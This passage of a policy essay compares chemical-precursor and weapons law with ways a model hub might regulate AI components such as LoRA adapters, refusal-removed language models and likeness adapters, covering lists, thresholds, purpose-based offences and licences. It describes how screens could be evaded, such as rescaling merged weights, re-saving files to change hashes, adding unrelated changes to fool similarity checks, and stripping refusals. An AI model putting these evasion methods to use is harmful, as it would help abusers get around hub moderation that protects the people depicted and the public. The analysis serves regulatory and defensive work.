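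Several entries describe families of chemicals. One in Schedule 2 covers every chemical with a certain arrangement of atoms around phosphorus, except those already in Schedule 1 and one substance exempted by name, the insecticide fonofos. The EU's draft for drug precursors has much the same structure.

The convention also covers binary weapons, whose two chemicals may mix only once the shell is in flight. A state could otherwise have argued that it owned no weapon, only two chemicals in separate containers. The drafters prevented this by defining a "key component" as the precursor that plays "the most important role in determining the toxic properties of the final product" and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals in the system. They counted key components as precursors and made the guidelines for Schedule 1 apply to a precursor used in the last stage of production, whether that stage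 takes place "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere".

The key component definition is the nearest thing in chemical law to a rule for adapters, since it classifies a part by its role in the finished product. Applying it to model components is an extrapolation. An adapter would meet the speed requirement because it loads in seconds, so the test would be which part does most to determine the harm. For a sexual image of a real person, that is the likeness adapter, because the base model can already draw bodies but can't reproduce that person's face. For a cyberattack, it is the base model, which could write the attack before anyone removed its refusals. A rule modelled on this definition would therefore list likeness adapters and powerful base language models, but not most adapters for language models.

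Hubs may not welcome the second half of that conclusion. A strong open-weight model has a great many legitimate uses, which under the weapons convention would move it towards Schedule 3 and lighter rules. The definition also works less well if neither part dominates. *LoRango* described pairs of adapters that misbehave only when combined, and the two adapters in such a pair may matter equally.

### Limits on strength and quantity

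A listed chemical is usually exempt from most rules in small quantities or at low concentrations. The EU's explosives-precursor regulation sets its limits by concentration. Members of the public can buy a restricted chemical freely up to one limit, and a member state may choose to license purchases up to a higher limit. Above that, only businesses and other professional users can have it.

| Chemical | Free sale to the public up to | Sale with a licence up to |
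|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 35% |
| Nitric acid | 3% | 10% |
| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 40% |

The limits differ because the chemicals have different properties and uses. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects at strengths below 12%, so the limit doesn't affect most household products. Someone who wants to misuse a weak solution has to concentrate it, which takes time, equipment and a willingness to take risks.

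American law mostly regulates by quantity. The DEA's rules set a threshold for many listed chemicals, and a seller must treat a sale as a regulated transaction only if it reaches that threshold. The threshold is 50 gallons, or 150 kilograms, for domestic sales of acetone, and 20 grams for ergotamine, a migraine medicine that is also a precursor of LSD. Sales to one customer within a calendar month are added together, so splitting an order within the month does not avoid the threshold. Some chemicals, such as iodine, have no threshold, so every sale is regulated.

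Iodine also shows how the two kinds of limit can work together. DEA exempts mixtures with 2.2% iodine or less, so the rules cover stronger solutions but not the weak antiseptic in a bathroom cabinet. The UN convention has a more general exemption for medicines, and for other preparations mixed so that the listed chemical cannot be easily used or recovered "by readily applicable means".

An adapter has a property that looks like concentration, which is the strength at which the user applies it. A hub might think of accepting a risky adapter only in a weak form, with its changes scaled down to a tenth. This would achieve nothing, because the user can set the strength to ten and get the original back. Merging the weak adapter into a model doesn't help much either. If W is the public base model and W′ the merged one, anyone can compute

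W + 10 × (W′ − W)

and recover the full effect, apart from small rounding errors. Concentrating hydrogen peroxide is slow and dangerous, whereas this takes one line of code. Under the UN's test, the adapter would be recoverable by readily applicable means at any dilution.

Quantity is not a useful threshold for model components, because one download is enough for any purpose. The threshold has to measure something else, such as how strongly a component changes a model's behaviour or how much work went into making it.

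### Identifying an adapter

Chemists can identify a substance by its structure, so a laboratory can prove that samples from two different factories are both acetone. Model files have no equivalent identifier. The obvious substitute is a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code that a computer calculates from every byte in a file. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and in practice no two different files share one.

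The trouble is how little it takes to make a file different. Opening an adapter and saving it in another number format changes the fingerprint, and so does editing the description stored inside it. LoRA adapters have a further weakness, because only the product of B and A affects the model. If someone doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, the product stays the same. More generally, for any invertible r by r matrix M,

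(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so there are infinitely many files that look different from the first number to the last and do exactly the same thing. Retraining on the same photographs gives yet another file. A list of fingerprints will still catch people who upload a deleted file again without a thought, and it produces practically no false positives, so a hub has every reason to keep one. Against anyone who is trying, it is like a chemical list that an illicit producer could escape by repainting the drum.

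#### By base model

A hub could instead list every adapter made for a certain base model. This rule is simple to state, and an adapter's settings file normally names its base model. An uploader can enter a false name, but the adapter must then fit the named model's matrices, and a test run would usually reveal a mismatch.

Such a rule covers far too much. If a base model has 10,000 adapters and 50 of them are abusive, the hub would restrict 9,950 harmless ones to reach the 50. This is like controlling every substance that reacts with acetone. The base model is more useful as half of a description, such as "an adapter for this image model that depicts a real person." That is much narrower, although the second half refers to the adapter's function.

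#### By function

To list an adapter by function, the hub loads it with its base model and observes what changes. Refusals are fairly easy to measure this way. The edit to GLM-5.3 cut its refusal rate so sharply that almost any threshold would separate the edited copy from the original. The threshold should be well below the original's rate, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

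Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that if someone keeps an unmodified copy of the base model, testers can run it alongside the modified model to find out whether a harmful output comes from the original or the later change. They are concerned with legal responsibility under EU law, but a hub must answer the same question, and it normally has the base model on its own servers.

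Other functions are harder to test. Software can recognise a famous face in an adapter's images, but it can't identify most private people or tell whether they agreed to be depicted. Rules that depend on facts outside the file, such as consent, belong with rules based on purpose. For chemistry, testers would need a set of dangerous questions and people able to mark the answers. The teacher's adapter might well score higher than its base model on some of them because it is better at chemistry. A functional rule would then have to limit how much an adapter could raise the score, and it is not clear who could decide what that limit should be.

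Unlike the alternatives, a listing by function covers adapters nobody has seen before. Retraining or re-saving a file does not change what it does, so the file stays covered. A listing by function works like the weapons convention's key component in this respect, and it probably has to be part of any serious list.

#### By similarity of weights

The closest counterpart to a family of esters is a rule that covers any adapter sufficiently similar to one already on the list. The comparison has to use the products BA, since the separate matrices can differ for no reason. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

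similarity = ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ / (‖B₁A₁‖ × ‖B₂A₂‖)

The upper part multiplies each number in one table of changes by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. The lower part divides by the sizes of the two tables. The answer is 1 if both adapters make the same change, even at different strengths, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

This takes little computation. A hub doesn't have to write out the full tables, because the upper part equals the result of the same operation on B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ (the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped). For two rank-16 adapters, these are 16 by 16 tables. For the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the calculation takes about 2 million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do that in a few milliseconds or less, so a hub could compare every new upload with a long list.

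The measure would still identify an adapter that had been re-saved, rescaled or trained a little more. But someone could easily evade it by adding an unrelated change, such as a faint drawing style. If the added change is as large as the original one, the similarity falls from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71. If it is three times as large, the similarity falls to 1/√10, or 0.32. The style might spoil the adapter's main effect, but the maker can keep trying until it doesn't. The hub could respond by lowering its limit, but it would then begin to catch harmless adapters that share some training data or started from the same popular file.

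Comparing weights is also an unreliable way to tell whether two components have similar effects. Two people who train adapters on different photographs of the same actor may end up with quite different weights. Controlling chemicals by family works because molecules with nearly the same structure often react in nearly the same way, but this is much less reliable for neural networks.

### Tests of a model's ancestry

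Whole models are easier to trace than adapters, because a fine-tune inherits its base model's weights and changes most of them only slightly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to test whether two models had separate origins. Training starts from random numbers, which affect the order of a model's internal units. Shuffling the units, with matching changes elsewhere, doesn't affect the output. The test makes many shuffled copies of one model and checks whether the original resembles the other model more closely than the copies do. It should not if the two models started from different random numbers.

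Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The test still worked after long fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat it by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers built a second version that first matches up the units of the two models. This version withstood such attempts and could also identify which parts of a smaller model came from a larger one.

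*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test, without access to weights, whether one model was derived from another. The test gives both models the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and compares the result with the agreement between unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of those the test identified as descendants were descendants, and it found 80–90% of all the descendants.

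Those are good results for a test that looks only at outputs, but on a large hub most of its flags could still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models descend from a listed model. A test that finds 85% of them catches 850. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand unrelated models, it produces about 3,000 false positives, so nearly four out of five flags are wrong. A hub has the weights of every model it hosts, so it would do better to use a test like Zhu and colleagues' and save output tests for models that run on someone else's server.

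Neither method applies directly to a separate adapter, which contains none of its base model's weights. But if someone has merged the adapter into a model, an ancestry test can find the base model, and the hub can subtract the base's weights. A difference of very low rank is a strong sign that someone merged in a LoRA adapter, and the hub can then examine the difference as it would any other adapter.

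The larger limitation is that ancestry tests can't determine whether a model is harmful. A copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed and a version that translates Portuguese poetry are equally descendants of GLM-5.3. But the tests can stop an uploader from hiding the base model, so that a rule based on a model's base and function is applied to the correct base.

### Computing power as a threshold

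The amount of computation used to modify a model is the closest thing in AI law to a quantity threshold. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Someone who modifies such a model may become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses what the act calls systemic risk.

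A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a teacher who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or roughly thirty thick textbooks:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- A third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
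- The teacher's fine-tune: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The EU's threshold is 500,000 times the teacher's total of 4.8 × 10¹⁷, so the teacher would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. That total is an upper figure, because an adapter takes somewhat less computation than a full fine-tune. The computer can skip part of the work for the frozen weights. Even a third of the fixed 10²³ is about 70,000 times the teacher's total. Practically no adapter on any hub will ever reach either threshold.

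That makes the EU's rule useless for finding dangerous adapters, though it was written for a different purpose, which was to decide who must write documentation and to spare small developers. Lowering the threshold would not help. A person can remove a model's refusals with very little or no training, and can make a likeness adapter from a couple of dozen photographs. The teacher, who trains on thirty textbooks, probably uses more computation than either, so a threshold low enough to cover the harmful files would probably cover the teacher's too.

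California's legislature used a similar figure for a different purpose in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and any "covered model derivative" from causing a catastrophe. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and copies combined with other software. A copy fine-tuned with more operations than that, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as a new model, and whoever fine-tuned it would have taken over the developer's duties.

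The bill would have left the original developer responsible for nearly all fine-tunes, since hardly anyone spends $10 million on one. This approach fits the view that a language model's danger lies mainly in its base. An adapter alone was probably not a derivative under the bill's wording, because it is not a copy of anything. It would have become part of a derivative when a user loaded it, which is too late for a hub to act.

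Computation does track one kind of risk, that of a company adding new abilities through large-scale further training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a mixed test for the EU, which combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a modification introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. Adapters would almost never reach the compute threshold, so their regulation would depend almost entirely on the check. Someone would have to perform it for each upload, or at least for each one flagged by a quicker test.

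## Laws that judge a component by its purpose

A list fails when people can alter an item faster than officials can describe it. A law can instead forbid people to make, hold or supply any item for certain purposes, without describing the item. Re-saving an adapter or swapping one ester for another does not evade such a rule, because the altered item still serves the same purpose. But no laboratory test or file fingerprint can show what an item is for, so someone has to prove its purpose from other evidence.

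### The weapons convention's general rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons in Article II, not in its schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. The definition covers every toxic chemical and precursor, listed or not, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a state can't justify stockpiling tonnes of nerve agent as research.

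The rule mattered in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The schedules did not cover Novichok agents until member states amended them the following year, but the agent was still a chemical weapon because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule, since waterworks everywhere use it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town.

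A rule this broad can cover things its drafters never intended. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and door knob. The rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The statute applied if read literally, but the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover a purely local assault.

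A similar rule for AI components would ban any that lacked a permitted purpose. No one would have to describe what makes an adapter dangerous, but the legality of millions of harmless files would depend on purposes their users have never had to state.

### Catch-all controls on exports

Export law backs up its lists with catch-all controls, which cover any item, listed or not, that is meant for a forbidden use. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

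American export rules require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge if a person deliberately avoids the facts, so a firm can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

A domestic equivalent in American drug law makes it a crime to distribute equipment, chemicals or materials that could be used to make a controlled substance if the supplier knows, intends or has reasonable cause to believe that someone will use them to make one illegally. The law covers laboratory glassware as well as unlisted solvents.

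Catch-all controls work best when a seller deals with a named customer whose address and stated purpose can be checked. A hub that allows anonymous downloads knows almost nothing about its users, so it would rarely have the knowledge that triggers the rule. American export controls also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so they probably wouldn't cover most public model files.

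The official notice would be easier to apply to AI model components. An authority could tell a hub that people were using a particular adapter for a forbidden purpose, and the hub would then need permission to keep distributing it. This is an extrapolation from export law. Such a notice would spare the hub from guessing users' motives, but only for files that an authority had already found.

### Intent, knowledge and design

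Laws about purpose can require proof of intent, knowledge or design. Intent is what the accused person wanted to happen. Knowledge is what that person knew about someone else's plans. Design is what the item is for, judged from its features and how its maker presents it.

If an anonymous user uploads a likeness adapter of a politician, a prosecutor trying to prove intent would have to identify the user and probably find revealing messages. To prove that the hub knew about the abuse, the prosecutor might look for complaints that its staff had read. Evidence of design is often on the download page, in the file's name, sample images and suggested prompts. That makes design the easiest of the three to prove, but a careful uploader can avoid leaving such evidence by choosing a neutral name and an ordinary sample image, such as a portrait of the politician in a suit.

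In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a challenge to a federal rule on kits of parts for home-made guns. The US legal definition of a firearm includes any weapon that "is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile. The Court held by seven votes to two that this covers at least some kits, including one that someone new to the kit had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. It did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the law. An adapter packaged with its base model and a program to run them resembles that kit. An adapter on its own is more like a single part, although the other components can often be downloaded for free. The decision interprets a firearms statute and does not apply directly to software.

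### The British offence on generators of child abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 is a rule of this kind, and it fits adapters unusually well. It concerns "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generators". The images were already illegal, but the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that the specially trained models were not. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page with links to models that depicted 128 named victims.

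The act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF, only certain provisions started on 29 June. Section 72 and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland were not among them, and on 25 August the official text of the act still marked them as prospective, with no start date.

#### What the offence covers

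The first part of the offence is to "make or adapt a thing for use" in producing CSA images or in "facilitating" their production. The word "adapt" covers people who start from someone else's model, as nearly all of these offenders do. The words "for use" distinguish them from the company that made the base model. Section 72 has no exemption for developers, although the factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Developers therefore depend on a court accepting that they did not make their model for this use.

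The word "facilitating" lets the law cover an adapter even though it does nothing alone. Without that word, a defendant could argue that the base model created the images and the adapter was only a table of numbers. The weapons convention had to define "key component" to defeat the same argument about binary shells. The British wording is simpler and broader because it applies regardless of which part contributes most.

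The act defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are information in electronic form, whether they are a small adapter or a merged model of many gigabytes. A website that generates the images on its own servers is a service. The definition also seems broad enough to cover a set of training photographs, if someone assembled it for this purpose.

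It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for this use. The offence depends on the purpose the thing was made or adapted for, whatever its holder intends, so a collector who never runs the adapter still commits it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

#### The defences

The accused has to prove the defences, and some of them apply only to certain charges:

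| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing arrived unrequested, and the person did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| The person did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person acted for the security services or for the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

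People who make or adapt a generator cannot plead ignorance, which is reasonable if "for use" means the use they intended. But the section does not specify whether the phrase means that or the use the generator is evidently suited to. A court will have to decide, and its decision will matter to someone who publishes an adapter for adult images that also turns out to make illegal ones.

Testing whether an adapter can make illegal images is difficult because the obvious method is to generate them. In November 2025 a speaker in the House of Lords warned that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government had just proposed a remedy, which *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) calls a "technology testing defence". The defence also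 covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

This part of the act lets a minister make regulations allowing chosen organisations to hold such generators for purposes like testing what a model can do. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the plan as a way for technology firms and child safety charities to check models before release. Such an authorisation resembles a licence to handle a controlled chemical. A small hub without one would have to rely on the defence for preventing crime, and it could not be sure the defence applied until a court had accepted it.

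#### The protection for hosts

An internet service provider does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if the user is not acting under the provider's control, the provider did not know what the file was when the user provided it, and the provider promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows. A hub that stores a stranger's adapter seems to fit this description well.

Hosts are better protected than other suppliers. Someone who emails the adapter to a friend must prove that they had no cause to suspect what it was, while a host is protected until it actually knows, even if it had good cause to suspect. The protection covers storage, so a hub that also lets visitors run the adapter on its own servers might not be able to rely on the same clause for that service.

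The protection has further limits. Managers who consent to a company's offence, or knowingly let it happen, also commit the offence. Section 77, which was also not in force in late August, covers anyone who runs or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It carries a higher sentence, of up to ten years in prison, but is harder to prove because the prosecution has to establish that intention.

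### Generators of intimate images of adults

Section 99 of the act, which concerns sexual images of adults, has applied since 29 June 2026. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing for use as a "generator of purported intimate images", which means one that creates such images or facilitates their creation. "Thing" has the same wide meaning as before and hosts have the same protection, but possession alone is not an offence. The maximum sentence is three years.

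The test under section 99 is whether a reasonable person, considering "all the circumstances", would think the accused made or supplied the thing for this use. A court can therefore look at the name, the sample images and the forum where someone posted the file, and it need not establish what the uploader privately wanted. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance issued in October, is meant to help police apply the offence to "nudification tools".

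Consent matters only as a defence, under which the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing without the depicted person's consent. A website operator can check identities, block uploaded photographs of strangers and refuse certain requests. Someone who publishes an adapter can do little once others have downloaded it. For some files, the only reasonable step may be to restrict who gets them, or not to publish them at all.

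### The EU's new bans

Two new bans took effect under the EU's AI Act on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes their wording. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent to that specific use. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

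The bans do not apply to every system that could produce such material. A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and offers it, breaks them in either of two situations:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

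In the first situation, a design rule like the British ones covers an app that advertises that it removes clothes from photographs, regardless of what its terms of service forbid.

The second situation has no close equivalent in the British offences because it can make a provider responsible without any bad purpose, which makes it more like a safety standard than a purpose rule. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. The safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, account for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people report. A general-purpose image service can therefore stay legal by maintaining good filters, while a competitor with the same base model and poor filters breaks the ban.

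A business or other organisation that uses an AI system, which the act calls a deployer, breaks the bans only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The act generally exempts private, non-professional use, so someone who makes such images at home will mostly face national criminal law instead.

Edits are exempt if they do not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown, such as correcting the colours in an existing picture. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, adds that the ban on child abuse material allows for defences under national law, which can cover criminal investigations and authorised testing.

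#### Adapters, bare weights and hubs

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The act's wording leaves much room for argument about model components, so the final guidelines could matter a great deal to hubs.

The main uncertainty is what counts as an "AI system". Under the act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter needs those components and a model as well. On this reading, someone who publishes an adapter for sexual images of a real person has not placed an AI system on the market. British law avoids the problem by covering any "thing" that facilitates the images.

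One could reply that the adapter's publisher has changed the intended purpose of a system that users already have. This argument is weak if the publisher supplies only a file, but stronger if the publisher runs the adapter on a website or packages it with the base model and an interface. The act's exemption for open-source systems would not protect the publisher in that case, because it does not cover the practices banned by Article 5. Using little computing power to make the adapter would not protect the publisher either, since the one-third compute rule concerns the duties of providers of general-purpose models.

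It is also unclear whether loading an adapter, which takes a few seconds and no programming, counts as a "significant technical modification" of the base system. If it does not, the provider of an image program that accepts any adapter may have to guard against abusive ones, even when the program runs on the user's own computer, where the user can usually remove the safeguards. If it does, the provider can disregard what the program does with other people's adapters, and the ban may not cover the adapter's publisher either, because a file is not a system. This second reading would leave a large gap in the ban.

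A hub that only stores files is probably not the provider of the systems people build from them. The AI Act also preserves the EU Digital Services Act's protection for hosts, which requires a host to act once it has actual knowledge of illegal content. A hub that runs adapters for visitors has a weaker case because it offers a working system.

On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. It did not include model hubs in this first request. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and not all of them are ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

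Another EU law may close part of the gap. In June 2026 the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a revised directive against child sexual abuse. INHOPE describes it as covering AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce abuse material, a phrase close to the British one. The directive still needed formal adoption, after which each country would have to write it into national law. It would not cover adapters that reproduce an adult's likeness.

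### The three test cases

#### Likeness adapters

Both laws fit likeness adapters better than any other component, but the outcome depends on the case. If a teenager makes an adapter of a 15-year-old classmate to produce sexual images, section 72 will, once in force, cover making it, keeping it and sending it to friends. If both are adults, section 99 already covers making and supplying the adapter. The EU bans clearly apply to a website that offers such images as a service, but probably not to the adapter file alone.

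An adapter that reproduces an actor's likeness for film posters is lawful in both places if nothing about it suggests another use. Other people could still load it on a base model that draws nudes. In that sense, every realistic likeness adapter facilitates intimate images, so only the purpose test protects the actor and the studio from liability. Some hubs have avoided the problem by banning all adapters of real people.

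Adult performers who want to sell sexual images of themselves are in a more difficult legal position. In Britain, an adapter published for that purpose counts as a generator of intimate images of a person, and the performer would have to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. In the EU, the performer's general permission may not be specific enough to cover every image a stranger makes. Both laws seem to favour offering a service that checks each request rather than a file that anyone can download.

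Purpose is even harder to judge when components are combined. Suppose one person uploads an innocent portrait adapter of a singer, another uploads an adapter that makes nudity more realistic but depicts nobody in particular, and a user loads both. The user's purpose is clear, but the uploaders may not have shared it, and a reasonable person looking at either page might see nothing wrong. A third person who posts instructions for combining the two shows the purpose much more clearly. If that person also packages the files together, the British offence of supplying a generator would be fairly easy to prove.

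#### Refusal-removed language models

Neither the British offences nor the EU bans apply to a language model merely because someone has removed its refusals. They cover images and similar material, whereas the worry about these models is weapons and hacking. A rule of the same design could cover those harms, for example by forbidding anyone to adapt a model to attack computers. It would apply to a copy that its maker advertised to criminals.

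Most people who upload models with the refusals removed could say they did it for general use, and many would be telling the truth. A rule that requires proof of a harmful purpose therefore leaves most of these files available. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each holder to have a permitted purpose. If that default applied to these files, novelists and security testers would easily qualify, but so would a criminal who claimed to be one of them, unless somebody checked the claim.

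The EU's approach of requiring safeguards would work better here because it doesn't depend on purpose, but it would also be much stricter. A model whose refusals have been removed lacks the safeguards such a rule would require, and GLM-5.3 complied with many harmful requests before anyone edited it. Applied to hacking, a ban on systems without reliable safeguards might cover the original model as well as the edited copies.

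#### The textbook chemistry adapter

The teacher's adapter breaks none of these laws, and would probably be allowed under any reasonable rule about purpose. Teaching is a peaceful use, and the training texts and lesson plans would support the teacher's account. A list based on test scores could have covered the adapter simply because it is good at chemistry. For harmless users, this difference is the strongest argument for judging components by purpose.

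Under a law that judges an adapter by its purpose, a teacher and a poisoner can download the same adapter and only the poisoner breaks the law. This is fair, but a hub can't use the law alone to decide which download to stop. If the adapter is dangerous enough for that to matter, the hub needs to know something about its users.

### Does protecting hosts discourage them from looking?

If a hub loses its legal protection once it knows that a component is illegal, it has a reason to avoid finding out. Suppose its staff test an adapter, get an ambiguous result and leave the adapter up. If the adapter later proves to be illegal, a prosecutor can use their notes to argue that the hub knew, while a competitor that tested nothing has no such notes. Testing may also involve making illegal images, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against it.

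The British wording makes this worse in one respect, because a hub can argue that it is still protected if its screening program flags files and nobody opens them. Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters, 50 of which are illegal generators. The program catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 files, so fewer than a third of the 145 flags are correct. A flag is therefore cause to suspect a file, but it is hard to call it knowledge. Checking all the flagged files at ten minutes each would take about 24 hours, so the workload is not much of an excuse for leaving them unopened.

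Article 7 of the Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem. Under it, a host does not lose its protection solely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. The protection for hosts in section 72 has no such clause. Adding one would reassure hubs that worry about being punished for investigating, though it would not excuse a hub that found an illegal generator and kept it.

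There is also a good case that the incentive not to look for illegal adapters is weaker than it seems. A hub that finds one can delete it promptly and remain protected, losing only material it should not want to keep. Complaints from victims, hotlines and the police will give the hub knowledge even if it does not look. English courts have long been willing to treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, much as American export officials do, so a hub that ignored an adapter named after a child and illustrated with sexual images would be taking a considerable risk.

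Other duties push hosts to check the content they hold. Since 29 June 2026, British law has required services to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, along with any copies they identify. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced that pornography sites must use technology to remove abuse material from their services. These duties concern images, so they would fit the sample pictures on an adapter's page better than the adapter itself. A duty to screen model files could follow the same pattern.

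Removing the protection would probably do more harm than keeping it. A hub with millions of files cannot guarantee that each one is legal, and if it could be prosecuted for illegal files it had missed, it would delete anything that looked risky. In the example above, it would delete about 100 harmless adapters to remove 45 illegal ones, and would still miss five. Large companies could pay for extra checks and lawyers, but small hubs run by volunteers might close.

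The protection probably discourages close testing more than ordinary moderation. Reading names, looking at sample images and comparing fingerprints take little effort and create little legal risk. Loading an adapter to see what it does takes much more effort and, for this kind of material, is legally dangerous, but it is the only reliable way to find a generator that its maker has described as something innocent. A good-faith clause and a simple way to become an authorised tester would deal with much of the problem. Parliament could go further and hold hosts to the "cause to suspect" standard for files that a screen has flagged. That would force someone to open the 145 files without making the hub responsible for files it had no reason to notice.

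## Licences, identity checks and restricted downloads

A hub could ask users their purpose before letting them download a file. Chemical law does this through registrations, licences and declarations, which require people to identify themselves and explain what they want before the goods move. Depending on the regime, the duty falls on the trader, the final user or the exporter.

### Traders, users and exporters

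American law puts the burden mainly on traders. A business that makes, distributes, imports or exports a List I chemical generally has to register with the DEA every year, separately for each site and for the particular chemicals it handles. The DEA considers the applicant's safeguards against diversion, record of obeying the law, any drug or chemical convictions, and experience. It must approve a distributor unless it finds that approval would be against the public interest.

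A firm that only buys the chemical for its own use generally needs no registration, and neither does a seller of List II chemicals. But in a regulated transaction, the seller has to identify the customer and check that a business placing an order exists. The DEA suggests in its rules looking in the telephone directory or asking the local chamber of commerce. This is a minimal check, but it stops someone from ordering solvent under a name they have just invented.

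End-use declarations make the customer accountable for the purchase too. Under the EU's current rules on drug precursors, a business that buys one of the more strictly controlled chemicals signs a statement of what it will use the chemical for. The statement proves little by itself, but if the buyer lied, it is signed evidence of the lie. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a similar declaration from governments. Before a member state allows the export of a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the convention, that country must certify who will use it and for what, and that nobody will transfer it onward.

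The UN convention also requires exporting countries to notify the importing country before shipping Table I drug precursors, if the importing country has asked for notice. The notice must give the names of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected point of entry and date of dispatch. Since 2006 the INCB has run an online system for these notices. Officials in the importing country can check whether the importer is a real company with a plausible need for the chemical, and object if not. The treaty doesn't require their consent, so an objection stops the shipment only if the exporting country acts on it.

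### One bottle of nitric acid

Suppose an amateur printmaker in the EU etches zinc plates with 10% nitric acid. That concentration is above the limit for free sale, so the printmaker needs a licence to buy it. Some member states don't issue these licences, but the printmaker's does.

The applicant has to show a real need and a legitimate use. The authority also considers whether a weaker solution or another substance would work. This application could fail on that point, because printmakers have other ways to etch a plate. The authority then looks at the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU, and plans for storing the acid. If it has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose, it must refuse. Otherwise it can issue a licence for one purchase or several, valid for up to three years.

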